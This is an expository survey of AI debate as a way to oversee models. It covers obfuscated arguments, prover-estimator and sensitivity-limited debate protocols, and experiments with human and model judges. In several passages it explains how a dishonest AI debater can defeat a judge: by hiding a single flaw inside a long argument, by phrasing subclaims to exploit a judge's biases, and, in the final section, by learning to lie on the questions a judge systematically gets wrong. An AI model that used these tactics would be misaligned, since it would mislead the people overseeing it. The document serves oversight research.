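The team had already run into an early form of the problem in 2019, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest argument relied on the Bernoulli principle, which relates the pressure in a fluid to its speed. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure its conclusion was wrong, because it seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the flaw. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. The team did not want to rely on that, since the judge would then have to compare two large arguments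 instead of ruling on one small claim.

### One flaw among a thousand steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten different steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. If the judge initially thought there was a 50% chance of an error, finding ten correct steps would lower that to about 49.7%. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the error.

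Ten choices between two branches can lead to any one of 1,024 steps. A debater who knows where the error is can take the judge to it in ten rounds, but one who has to guess at each branch will reach it in only about one debate in a thousand. Debate needs so little of the judge's time because the debaters know where to look, and they don't when the flaw is hidden. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise describes the honest side as unable to do better than guess at random.

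Heavier penalties for proven errors would not help much if the judge also makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects one correct step in a thousand, ten checks would reject a flawless argument about 1% of the time and the flawed one about 2%. The honest debater would then receive a penalty large enough to deter the dishonest one, and would receive it half as often as the dishonest debater.

Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater in the classic protocols loses if they cannot find a flaw in the opponent's argument. An obfuscated argument therefore lets the dishonest side force a draw. If honest and dishonest answers do equally well, training does not favor the honest ones.

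### Honest arguments are long too

A judge could refuse to trust long arguments in which every claim must hold, but this would also rule out many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees of honest arguments for two of their physics questions. For one question, the tree already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. At the leaves, the debaters' confidence in a claim differed by at most about 100% versus 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a leaf claim, which Barnes and Christiano call "probably unreasonable" to expect. For a question about three icebergs, the tree had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a leaf. If the judge had ruled on one of the other nodes, the honest debater would probably have lost, and would have had to restructure that part of the argument.

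A difference of four percentage points per claim has a large effect when an argument depends on many claims. If a conclusion needs 30 independent claims and each has a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.96³⁰, or about 29%. So the dishonest debater can accept that each claim is very likely true and still argue that the conclusion is probably false. The honest debater has to persuade the judge that the claims are practically certain, and a judge who knows little physics can rarely be that sure.

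A judge can't reliably identify a dishonest debater by looking for signs that an argument was made up for the occasion and doesn't reflect how the debater reached the answer, because honest experts make such arguments too. A physicist may see quickly that an energy argument will solve a problem because she has solved many like it. To convince a layperson, she has to replace that experience with a long chain of small steps, and her expertise may be little help in finding an error in an opponent's chain. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write out, in reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson can check step by step.

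### Which arguments can still be trusted

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters may be unable to find the flaws in large arguments, and that a judge should then trust an argument only if random checks would have exposed an error. The argument must therefore be either small enough for the checks to find a single flaw or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many. If one step in a 20-step argument is wrong, ten random checks find it half of the time. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, ten checks find at least one of the errors about 65% of the time.

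They had originally hoped that debaters could verify even exponentially large arguments by exploring a few branches, a hope they now call "overly optimistic". They say that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA (Merlin–Arthur). This is the class of problems for which a single untrusted party can write a polynomial-length proof that a judge can check in polynomial time with the help of random numbers. Barnes told Filan that the team was not sure it had all of the underlying theory right. Debate could still help with arguments too large for an unaided person, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the model.

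They believe that many important decisions lack a justification of this kind. They suggest either finding a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or finding grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without arguing through it step by step. In October 2026, Li and colleagues still called obfuscated arguments a major obstacle for earlier protocols. Later protocols, beginning with the one proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), take the first approach by limiting how far a conclusion may depend on any one part.

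### Objections and replies

Readers of the December 2020 post suggested several solutions. One reader proposed that both debaters first write out their whole argument in language the judge can understand, then quote passages from each other's text. The honest debater could challenge any unsupported sentence by asking for the passage that supports it. A member of the project replied that this would work, and was close to how they would probably run debates in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full. The proposal therefore doesn't help with the longer arguments that had made debate look so powerful.

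Another reader suggested starting a second debate about whether the dishonest argument was obfuscated. The team called this the obvious next step but doubted that the honest debater could win it. An expert may be suspicious of an argument only because, after working on many physics problems, they feel the approach is likely to get messy, and debate is poor at conveying that kind of knowledge to someone without the experience. This is a good reply if the expert can't put the suspicion into words, but the team had not tried the second debate, so nobody knows how often experts can't.

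Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, was unsure whether the problem would arise in practice. He thought general techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it, but he did not name any and said he was confused about the question. He also noted that the problem affects iterated amplification, where there is no opponent and a model can split a question into parts it doesn't know how to answer.

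One commenter doubted that the approach would work for most real disagreements. He argued that people with opposed worldviews each have assumptions that let them dismiss the other side's objections, so they will never agree on whether each step is valid. Nobody in the discussion fully answered him. His objection matters little for the physics questions, which the team chose because they have one clearly right answer, but it matters a good deal for policy questions, where judges may disagree about the leaf claims themselves. Finding the disputed step would not resolve that disagreement, because the problem lies with the judge.

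### How much the experiments can show

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, that the team had looked over a number of obfuscated arguments and found them convincing, and that the case was "really not very solid". Neither post gives the number of debates or the share in which judges chose the right answer, so readers cannot tell whether the rules ever met the 90% target.

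This matters less for finding weaknesses. One dishonest tactic that works is enough to show that a set of rules is flawed, and people who know the rules well are best placed to find such a tactic. The ambiguity about the iceberg, for example, was a real failure regardless of who was debating.

The claim that a judge *cannot* tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones needs more evidence. The people who reached this view had written the rules, argued both sides and in some cases composed the arguments themselves. When asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, a member of the project answered "Not systematically". A better physicist might have found the errors quickly. The choice of questions may also have made the problem look more common than it is, since the team avoided any question with a simple, decisive argument for the right answer.

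Barnes wanted someone to test whether people can tell obfuscated decompositions from honest ones. But she thought it would not be very reassuring if they could, because people don't usually think in obfuscated arguments and may be bad at inventing them, while a model rewarded for winning debates could become very good at it.

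## Proofs that restrict how an argument may depend on its parts

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when an argument is too long to check, a judge should trust it only if it could survive a few errors. Two later protocols make this a rule of the debate by limiting how strongly a conclusion may depend on any one subclaim. An honest debater can then beat a false claim even if nobody knows which of its subclaims is false.

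### Prover-estimator debate

In earlier recursive debates, Bob had to pick the false subclaim, which he cannot do if Alice's argument is obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this task away from him in their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, divides the claim and also chooses where the debate continues. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. A debate runs like this:

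1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the claim is true. A random draw with Bob's probability produces a provisional answer, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on how the subclaims before it turned out.
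4. Random draws with these probabilities provisionally settle the subclaims, and the aggregation rule turns them into an answer to the claim above. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's reward is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.

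At the last level, the judge's ruling on the chosen leaf claim replaces the drawn answer in step 4. The rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so this ruling carries the most weight.

Step 4 tests whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. If he gives a claim a probability of 20% but gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 90% for the claim, Alice can profit from the difference.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that all 1,000 steps of an argument hold. One step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob doesn't need to find it, because he can give the whole claim a probability of zero and say that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely to be the one. Each step then has a 99.9% chance of holding. These probabilities are consistent, because in every case Bob considers possible, one step is false and the claim fails. Alice can now only pick a step and bet against Bob's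 99.9%. If she bets that it is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so she averages zero. She would have earned the opening reward by honestly answering that the argument fails.

Bob must know whatever Alice knows about the flaw. If she had planted the error herself and he couldn't find it, she could pick that step, say that his estimate of 99.9% was far too high and gain 0.999, even though the judge's ruling had just shown her argument to be wrong. A reader asked about this case in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary posted by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Irving replied that the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or her context. If Alice is a much stronger model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

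### Why an honest argument has to be stable

Bob can raise the same small doubts about each part of an honest argument, so a true claim has to withstand them. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 published papers support the assumption of parallel movement in the minimum-wage example, and that 66 of them do. To keep the example short, the judge rules on each paper directly, and the rewards quadruple each round, from 1/16 for the opening draw to 1/4 for the consistency test and 1 for the judge's ruling.

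Bob lies and gives the claim a probability of zero, so Alice loses the opening 1/16. If he then tells the truth about the papers, the majority comes out in favour and Alice gains 1/4. If he instead stays consistent with his lie, he has to make at least 17 of the 66 papers fail in every draw, so his doubts average at least 17/66, or about 26%, per paper. Alice could then pick a paper he doubts at least that much and gain at least that amount when the judge confirms it. In both cases she gains more than the 1/16 she lost.

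If only 50 papers support the claim, one failure breaks the majority. Bob can give each of them 98%, and Alice then gains 0.02 from the judge's ruling. That is less than the 1/16 (about 0.06) she lost because of his lie, so Bob has benefited from lying even though Alice told the truth throughout.

Stability is the condition that separates these two cases. If Bob's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, the resulting probability of the conclusion must be within ρ times ε:

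|P[conclusion holds, given the true answers] − P[conclusion holds, given Bob's probabilities]| ≤ ρ · ε

For the 66 papers, the smallest ρ that works is 66/17, or about 3.9. For the 50 papers, it is 50. The rewards have to grow by a factor of at least ρ each round, because otherwise Bob could split a large lie into many small ones that reduce his reward only slightly.

How often the majority breaks depends heavily on whether Bob's doubts are correlated. If he gives each of the 66 papers an independent 10% chance of failing, the majority almost never breaks. If he says the papers fail 17 at a time, the majority can break up to 39% of the time, even though each paper still has a 10% chance of failing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first defined stability with ρ below 1, so errors had to shrink between the subclaims and the claim. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's illustration, 90% confidence in each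 subclaim should produce roughly 95% confidence in the claim. A later form of the analysis covers correlated doubts and allows ρ above 1.

Only honest arguments need to be stable. An honest Bob can defeat a false claim on average whatever its structure, as in the example with 1,000 steps. A lack of stable arguments therefore makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program whose author has put all the logic into one giant function. Even without finding a bug, the reviewer can be fairly sure the program has some. An honest programmer can respond with tests that overlap enough to support the code even if the reviewer slightly distrusts each one.

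### Averages, and a leader who commits first

The guarantee holds on average over a set of questions. In any single debate, Alice may gain from a false claim, because her reward depends on random draws and on which subclaim she picks. The reward for honesty is small. With ρ = 4 and three levels of decomposition, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average of 1/256 per debate, while the judge's ruling alone can move her score by almost 1. Training would need many debates to detect that reward, and the score from one debate about one minimum-wage paper would be very weak evidence about that paper.

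The guarantee also depends on who commits first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader chooses a strategy, and a follower sees it and picks the best reply. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has chosen the best strategy given how the follower will reply. Here, Alice is the leader and Bob is the follower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might choose, Bob has a reply that makes dishonesty unprofitable, but the reply may be different for each strategy. They therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

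Their proof shows that a good reply exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. It constructs Bob's probabilities by repeatedly correcting whatever error Alice could still exploit, and each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has. The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of 2^(2*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a million for ten subclaims and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 99. A trained model far smaller than the bound might do well, but the theorem does not guarantee this for a claim that rests on 99 papers.

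### Letting Bob reject a fragile argument

In 2026, Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probabilities with a direct test of how fragile Alice's argument is. Their protocol handles the same class of problems. Before the debate, everyone agrees on the aggregation rule and on a limit ρ for its sensitivity. At each level:

1. Alice divides the current claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. If the rule applied to these answers does not give the answer she is defending, she loses.
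2. Bob computes how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same computation, and the debate continues there.

When the debate reaches a leaf claim, the judge rules on it. Alice wins if her answer matches the ruling and loses otherwise.

An honest Alice who has an argument below the limit always wins, whatever Bob does. If she defends a false claim, Bob has a known minimum chance of catching her in each run, whatever she does, and he can repeat the debate until he is almost certain to catch her. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both, the best choice against any opponent. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one also holds for every individual question.

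### Fractional block sensitivity

The measure in step 2 comes from the study of how many queries an algorithm needs to evaluate a function. Here *f* is the aggregation rule and *z* is Alice's answers to the *q* subclaims. A set *B* of subclaims is sensitive if reversing exactly the answers in *B* reverses the conclusion. With 66 of 99 papers in favour, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive set, and every sensitive set includes at least 17 of them.

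Fractional block sensitivity is the solution of a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the constraints are all linear. It gives each sensitive set *B* a weight *w*_B:

fbs_z(*f*) = the maximum of Σ_B *w*_B, subject to *w*_B ≥ 0 for every sensitive set *B*, and Σ_{B containing i} *w*_B ≤ 1 for every subclaim *i*

This is the number of ways to overturn the conclusion if no subclaim may be used more than once in total. The 66 papers can be split into three separate groups of 17, with 15 left over. "Fractional" means that groups can overlap if each counts only in part, which uses the leftover papers and raises the total from 3 to 66/17.

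Every linear program has a dual, a mirror-image problem with the same solution. Here the dual gives each subclaim a weight *t*_i:

fbs_z(*f*) = the minimum of Σ_i *t*_i, subject to *t*_i ≥ 0 for every subclaim *i*, and Σ_{i in B} *t*_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive set *B*

This assigns weights to the subclaims, keeping the total as small as possible while giving every set of errors that could reverse the conclusion a combined weight of at least 1. In the example, each of the 66 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 papers get 0, so the total is again 66/17. Bob divides each subclaim's weight by the total to get his probability of picking it. He therefore picks one of the 66 supporting papers at random, each with equal probability.

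Leaving out the 33 papers reduces the number of picks Bob needs. Li and colleagues point out that the robust computations of Chen and colleagues correspond to giving every answer the same weight. If all 99 papers had weight 1/17, the total would be 99/17, about 5.8, and Bob would need about 50% more picks to find a false one.

The program can be large, since 99 subclaims have 2⁹⁹ subsets and each sensitive subset adds a constraint. It is easy to solve for a majority vote, because only the number of papers in a set matters, but could take much longer for an irregular rule over many subclaims.

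### The chance of catching a false claim

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, but fewer than half do. Then at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are false, and Bob has at least a 17/66 chance, about 26%, of finding one. If Alice says that 50 papers support the claim, as few as one entry could be false, so Bob's chance can be as low as 1/50. If the rule is that all 99 must hold, his chance can be as low as 1/99.

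The general proof uses the same reasoning. If Alice's answer to a claim is wrong, let *B* be the subclaims that she answered wrongly. *B* cannot be empty, because the rule gives the right conclusion whenever all the answers to the subclaims are right. Correcting the answers in *B* changes the conclusion from wrong to right, so *B* is a sensitive set, and its weights in the dual add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, or Alice would already have lost. Bob therefore picks a subclaim in *B* with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice has to defend a false answer one level down, where the same reasoning applies. After *d* levels, the probability that the judge sees a false leaf claim, or that Alice has already lost, is at least ρ^(−*d*).

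With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each run. Because (63/64)²⁹³ is just under 0.01, 293 runs are enough for a 99% chance of catching it at least once. Alice answers 99 subclaims at each of the three levels in a run, so 293 runs need at most about 87,000 answers from her, while the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, leaf claims. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the judge's work to a single leaf claim, but the debaters would then have to work through the whole tree.

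The saving depends almost entirely on how the parts support the whole. This table uses the same tree of 970,299 leaf claims throughout, with the sensitivity limit set just high enough to admit each argument:

| What Alice claims at every level | Errors needed to reverse it | Sensitivity | Runs for a 99% chance of catching a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most must hold, and 66 of 99 do | 17 | 3.9 | 268 |
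| Most must hold, and 50 of 99 do | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |
| All must hold, and all 99 do | 1 | 99 | about 4.5 million |

In the last row, sampling takes more work than reading every leaf claim once. If Alice instead argues that an "all must hold" claim is *false*, she only has to name a subclaim that fails. Bob picks that one, and the sensitivity is 1. So the limit makes a long chain of necessary steps hard to defend, but not hard to refute.

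These figures assume that the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose the judge gets 1% of leaf claims wrong at random. An honest Alice would then lose at least one of 293 runs about 95% of the time, so a single loss would no longer prove that she lied. The judge would have to look at how often she loses, which would be about 1% of runs if she is honest and 2.5% if she is dishonest and caught as rarely as the theorem allows. Telling these rates apart with 99% confidence would take roughly 1,500 runs.

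Repeating the debate doesn't help against errors that the judge makes every time. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined judges who rate any claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could phrase them to exploit this. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem, because it can make the full argument wrong even if somebody checks every part.

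### A matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same terms. They assume that every decomposition in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and that the checker sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice, has an honest Bob's help and may ask for human judgement on *m* leaf claims. However the checker chooses those *m* claims, some set of leaf claims would reverse the conclusion if their answers changed, and the probability that the checker asks about any claim in that set is at most *m*/ρ^*d*. If the checker asks about none of them, it cannot tell whether the conclusion is true or false.

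For ρ = 4 and three levels, a checker needs at least 63 questions to be right 99% of the time, while the protocol uses 293 runs. The ratio stays about the same as ρ and *d* grow, so the protocol is optimal up to a constant factor at that level of confidence.

The lower bound treats human judgement as a black box that people can query but not inspect. It also assumes that the leaf questions are all different and that any combination of answers is possible. If all 99 leaf questions were the same, one query would settle them.

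Real questions are often related in some way, so the bound may be too pessimistic in practice. An opponent who knows the literature on the minimum wage has some idea which papers are weak, and would not choose among 66 papers at random. Neither the protocol nor the lower bound accounts for Bob having this kind of knowledge. Li and colleagues name using it as one possible way to get past the limit.

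Another way is to assume more about the judge. Chen and colleagues show that one query is enough, even for a fragile computation, if the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Changing one value of such a polynomial means changing many others, so a random check is likely to expose the change. A standard method can extend any fixed database into a low-degree polynomial. But human judgement is not a fixed database, and nobody knows a formula that links what a person would say about one study to what they would say about the next.

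### Knowing the structure without knowing the flaw

In the 2018 theorem, Bob has to know which of Alice's subclaims is false. In Li and colleagues' protocol, he needs only the aggregation rule and her answers, from which he can work out how the conclusion depends on each subclaim. For example, he can pick one of 66 papers at random without knowing anything about labour economics. An ordinary program with the same information could make all of Bob's moves. Using one would also stop a dishonest Bob from steering the debate towards claims that the judge tends to get wrong.

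This makes the structure of the argument much more important, because the computation starts from the stated rule. If the rule is wrong, the sensitivity is wrong too, and Alice has a reason to misstate the rule. In the minimum-wage paper, the top claim needs all three of its subclaims, which gives a sensitivity of 3. If Alice could persuade everyone that any two were enough, the sensitivity would fall to 1.5. Her argument would look safer, and one false subclaim would no longer count against the conclusion.

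A missing subclaim causes the same kind of problem. If nobody notices that the list has no subclaim about when the agent chose its analysis, Bob cannot sample the false part, and Alice wins every run. Li and colleagues reject decompositions that people cannot easily verify, but that does not help when a bad decomposition looks obviously fine.

### Sound arguments that the limit excludes

Bob can check a conjunction of a few claims in a manageable number of runs. In the example tree for the minimum-wage paper, the top claim depends on three subclaims, one of which needs two leaf claims and another of which needs a majority of 99 papers. If 66 papers make up that majority, errors among the papers are the hardest for Bob to find, and he finds one in at least 8.6% of runs (1/3 × 17/66). He needs 52 runs for a 99% chance of finding one, while the tree has 102 leaf claims.

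A long mathematical proof does much worse. If a proof has 1,024 steps, all of them necessary, Alice can keep dividing it in half, and each division has a sensitivity of only 2. But it takes ten levels of division to reach a single step, so Bob's chance of finding one false step in a run is 1 in 1,024. A 99% chance would take about 4,700 runs, which is no less work than reading the whole proof. The proof therefore meets a limit of ρ = 2 but is still impractical to check this way. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes concluded that the original definition of stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step.

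Li and colleagues see this as a natural restriction. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on many uncertain human judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. Their view is convincing for empirical research, where small doubts about many judgements add up and good work already avoids such arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of researchers who repeat a meta-analysis, leaving out a different study each time, to see whether the conclusion changes.

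The defence is weaker when each step is close to certain. Needing every step does not make a correct proof less trustworthy. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check all the steps, so there is no need to sample them. The real loss is long arguments whose steps are reliable but which nobody has put into a form that a machine can check. A legal contract in which every passage has to be right, an example that Chen and colleagues use, is one such case.

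Adding evidence can make some of these arguments more stable. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or putting it to several people and taking the majority answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable decompositions exist if every human judgement in the argument rests on enough independent pieces of evidence. If each piece has a two-in-three chance of supporting the correct answer, the majority of 101 independent pieces will support it more than 99.9% of the time.

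But if all 101 pieces rest on the same faulty dataset, the majority is no more reliable than a single piece. Many of the 66 papers on the minimum wage might use the same employment records, for example. The protocol cannot detect this shared dependence, and here a mistake does affect safety, because Alice's argument would pass the sensitivity test and still be wrong. Someone has to know how the evidence was produced, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how a judge could establish that.

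Barnes called the result an impressive piece of theory but said that it should not greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had never doubted that a judge could be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and saw the hard part as recognising the honest ones among them. Some long, fragile arguments, such as the proof behind the primality test, deserve trust because the debaters would quickly notice a false part. Neither protocol takes this into account, so both treat an honest proof the same way as an obfuscated argument with the same structure.

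Stability is also not enough on its own, because both protocols require Alice to know the right answer to every subclaim that comes up. Barnes mentions a model that has learned to translate without any examples of translated text. It may translate a sentence correctly and still have no compact argument for its translation that a person could follow.

How much the restriction weakens debate depends on how often an honest debater can find a stable argument, which cannot be determined from the proofs. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, proposed a test in which debaters argue about whether the proof of one theorem uses another. The debaters can see a textbook proof, but the judge cannot. Alternative proofs may exist, so the debaters would have to argue about which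 one a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

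## Experiments in which people and weaker models judge debates

Since 2022, several research groups have measured how often judges pick the right answer after reading a debate, using questions whose answers the researchers already knew. These experiments provide the error rates missing from the OpenAI team's posts. The judges all read free text rather than a tree of claims with a stated rule for combining them, so the results are much stronger evidence of how people and models judge a whole argument than of how they judge its structure.

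### Stories the judge has not read

The first of these experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words, many of them science fiction stories. Someone who had read the passage played the AI system, and someone who had not read it played the supervisor.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested debates in which neither side replied to the other in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Writers who knew the passage produced one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and judges who had not read the whole passage chose between the two answers. Short excerpts that people had picked from the passage made the judges more accurate, but the arguments did not. In a second experiment that year, each side also replied to the other, and judges who read these exchanges did about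 as well as judges who read no arguments.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters argue for longer and hid the passage from the judge, who saw only the arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers traced 46% of the judges' errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52% of their errors in consultancies to a consultant who kept the relevant evidence from them. Honest debaters should make fewer such mistakes as they become more skilful, while more skilful consultants should mislead judges this way more often. If so, debate's advantage should grow as AI systems improve.

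Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Model judges who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 48% of the time, and human judges 60%. After a debate, the figures were 76% and 88%. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of a speech and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate, which suggests that the extra skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

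### What a verified quotation settles

Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment could rely on verified quotations without trusting either debater, because a program compared each quotation with the passage and marked whether the words appeared there. A verified quotation is therefore a leaf claim ("these words are in the passage") that a machine has already checked.

Verifying a quotation does not establish that it supports the debater's answer. Suppose the question is why a captain left her post. The dishonest debater quotes her telling a friend that the air was making her ill. The honest debater quotes her diary, where she admits that the illness was an excuse. Both quotations pass the check, and the judge still has to see that the second undermines the first. Verification removes false leaf claims, but when a true one is misleading, the opponent has to find the passage that the other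 side left out.

Accuracies of 84% and 88% show that people can often do this when the evidence is a few lines from a story. But those figures include easier cases, where the honest debater could quote the sentence that answers the question and the dishonest one had nothing to counter it with. Judging those cases takes little skill in weighing arguments. Parrish and colleagues likewise found that excerpts helped judges when arguments didn't.

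Hiding the passage also gives judges very little information to start with, so almost anything a debater reveals can help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can see the passage. They infer that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from checking it better.

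Finding evidence is still useful. A reviewer with an hour for the minimum-wage paper won't have read the agent's code or logs, so an opponent who quotes the right line from them saves the reviewer a lot of work. Hiding the passage from judges is a fair model of a supervisor who lacks time but a poor model of one who lacks ability, since any of these judges could have answered the question after reading the story. A supervisor who can see every line of an econometric argument but can't follow it needs help other than finding evidence.

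### The choice of baseline

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) examined the gap in ability in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Weaker models judged free-text debates between stronger ones on nine tasks. Some tasks used passages hidden from the judge, as in the earlier experiments. In others, which covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw and differed from them only in ability.

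Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Debate also beat a judge answering the question alone on tasks where the passage was hidden, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks.

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from their different baselines. An AI system in ordinary use would usually argue for the answer it thinks is right, so consultancy with a randomly assigned answer looks worse than the ordinary use it is meant to represent. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with no arguments at all, a baseline that is harder to beat. Kenton and colleagues also ran a version in which the debater or consultant chose its own answer. In that version, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy, which is better evidence for debate than the comparison with random assignment.

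### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues did not assign positions to the debaters. In their version of debate, one model (the proposer) writes an answer, and a second (the critic) reads it and says whether it agrees. Both then argue in free text. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem, the answer and the speeches, and decides whether the answer is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer and there is no critic.

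The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A program can check the answers to both, so the researchers knew when a verdict was wrong.

The main measure was macro-F1 rather than accuracy. The strongest model in the programming tests solved about 74% of the problems by itself, so a judge who approved all its answers would be right about 74% of the time. For "correct" verdicts, F1 combines the share of approved answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge approves. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "incorrect" verdicts. A judge who approved everything would score only about 0.42.

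Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of the five pairs of models: Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B as judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. In the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the Qwen pair was about half as large.

Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to approve fewer wrong answers. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, this is more useful than rejecting fewer right answers, because rewarding a flawed answer teaches a model that the flaw is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward.

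Elasky and colleagues argue that debate succeeded with some pairs and failed with others because the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge. Once the critic had spoken, those judges also did far less checking of their own and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise.

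Both conditions held or failed together, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post that adds mathematics problems, they instead say that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. A developer with a weak judge should look for a better critic if the gap between critic and judge is what counts, but a better critic may not help if the judge has to reach a minimum level.

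Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, since a judge who read the answer and one independent critique did about as well as one who read the whole exchange. That result comes from models that were not being trained on the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning with debate, an extra turn helped more when the judge was weaker.

The tasks probably explain much of this. If a program is wrong, it fails on some input, and the critic can name that input. "The program gives the wrong output for this input" is a leaf claim, and the judge can check it by hand. The aggregation rule is part of the task, because everyone knows that one failure on a permitted input is enough to reject a program. An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the hope that judges could "falsify local claims as a proxy for global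 claims". That works well when the judge already knows how the local claim bears on the global one. A critic of the minimum-wage paper who shows that the agent tried fourteen groups before choosing teenagers would still have to explain why this undermines a p-value below 0.05, and a rebuttal might be more useful there.

### Why an accurate judge may not reward honesty

The judge who approves everything also shows that a judge can often be right without rewarding truth more than falsehood. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring an oversight method by how much more reward an AI system gets for arguing for the truth than for arguing for a falsehood. For this judge the difference is zero, because wrong answers get as much reward as right ones, even though the judge is right 74% of the time.

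Accuracy also ignores how sure the judge is. Suppose an AI system's reward is the probability that the judge assigns to its answer. A judge who assigns 51% to the right answer on every question is 100% accurate, but the reward is only 0.02 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Another judge assigns 95% to the right answer on nine questions out of ten and 5% on the tenth. This judge is only 90% accurate, but the reward is on average 0.72 higher for a right answer. Training would be much faster with the second judge.

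Two judges can have the same accuracy and the same average difference between truth and falsehood, yet reward different behaviour. For example, two judges might each be right 80% of the time, but one makes random slips while the other always gets a particular kind of question wrong. Telling the truth is the best policy on every question with the first judge, but a system that learns to recognise the questions the second judge gets wrong earns most by lying on those and telling the truth on the rest.

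Michael, Khan and their colleagues assigned each debater an answer, so the debaters could not choose between truth and falsehood. An accuracy of 84% or 88% shows that the honest side usually won, but not what a debater would learn to do on questions where the honest side usually lost.

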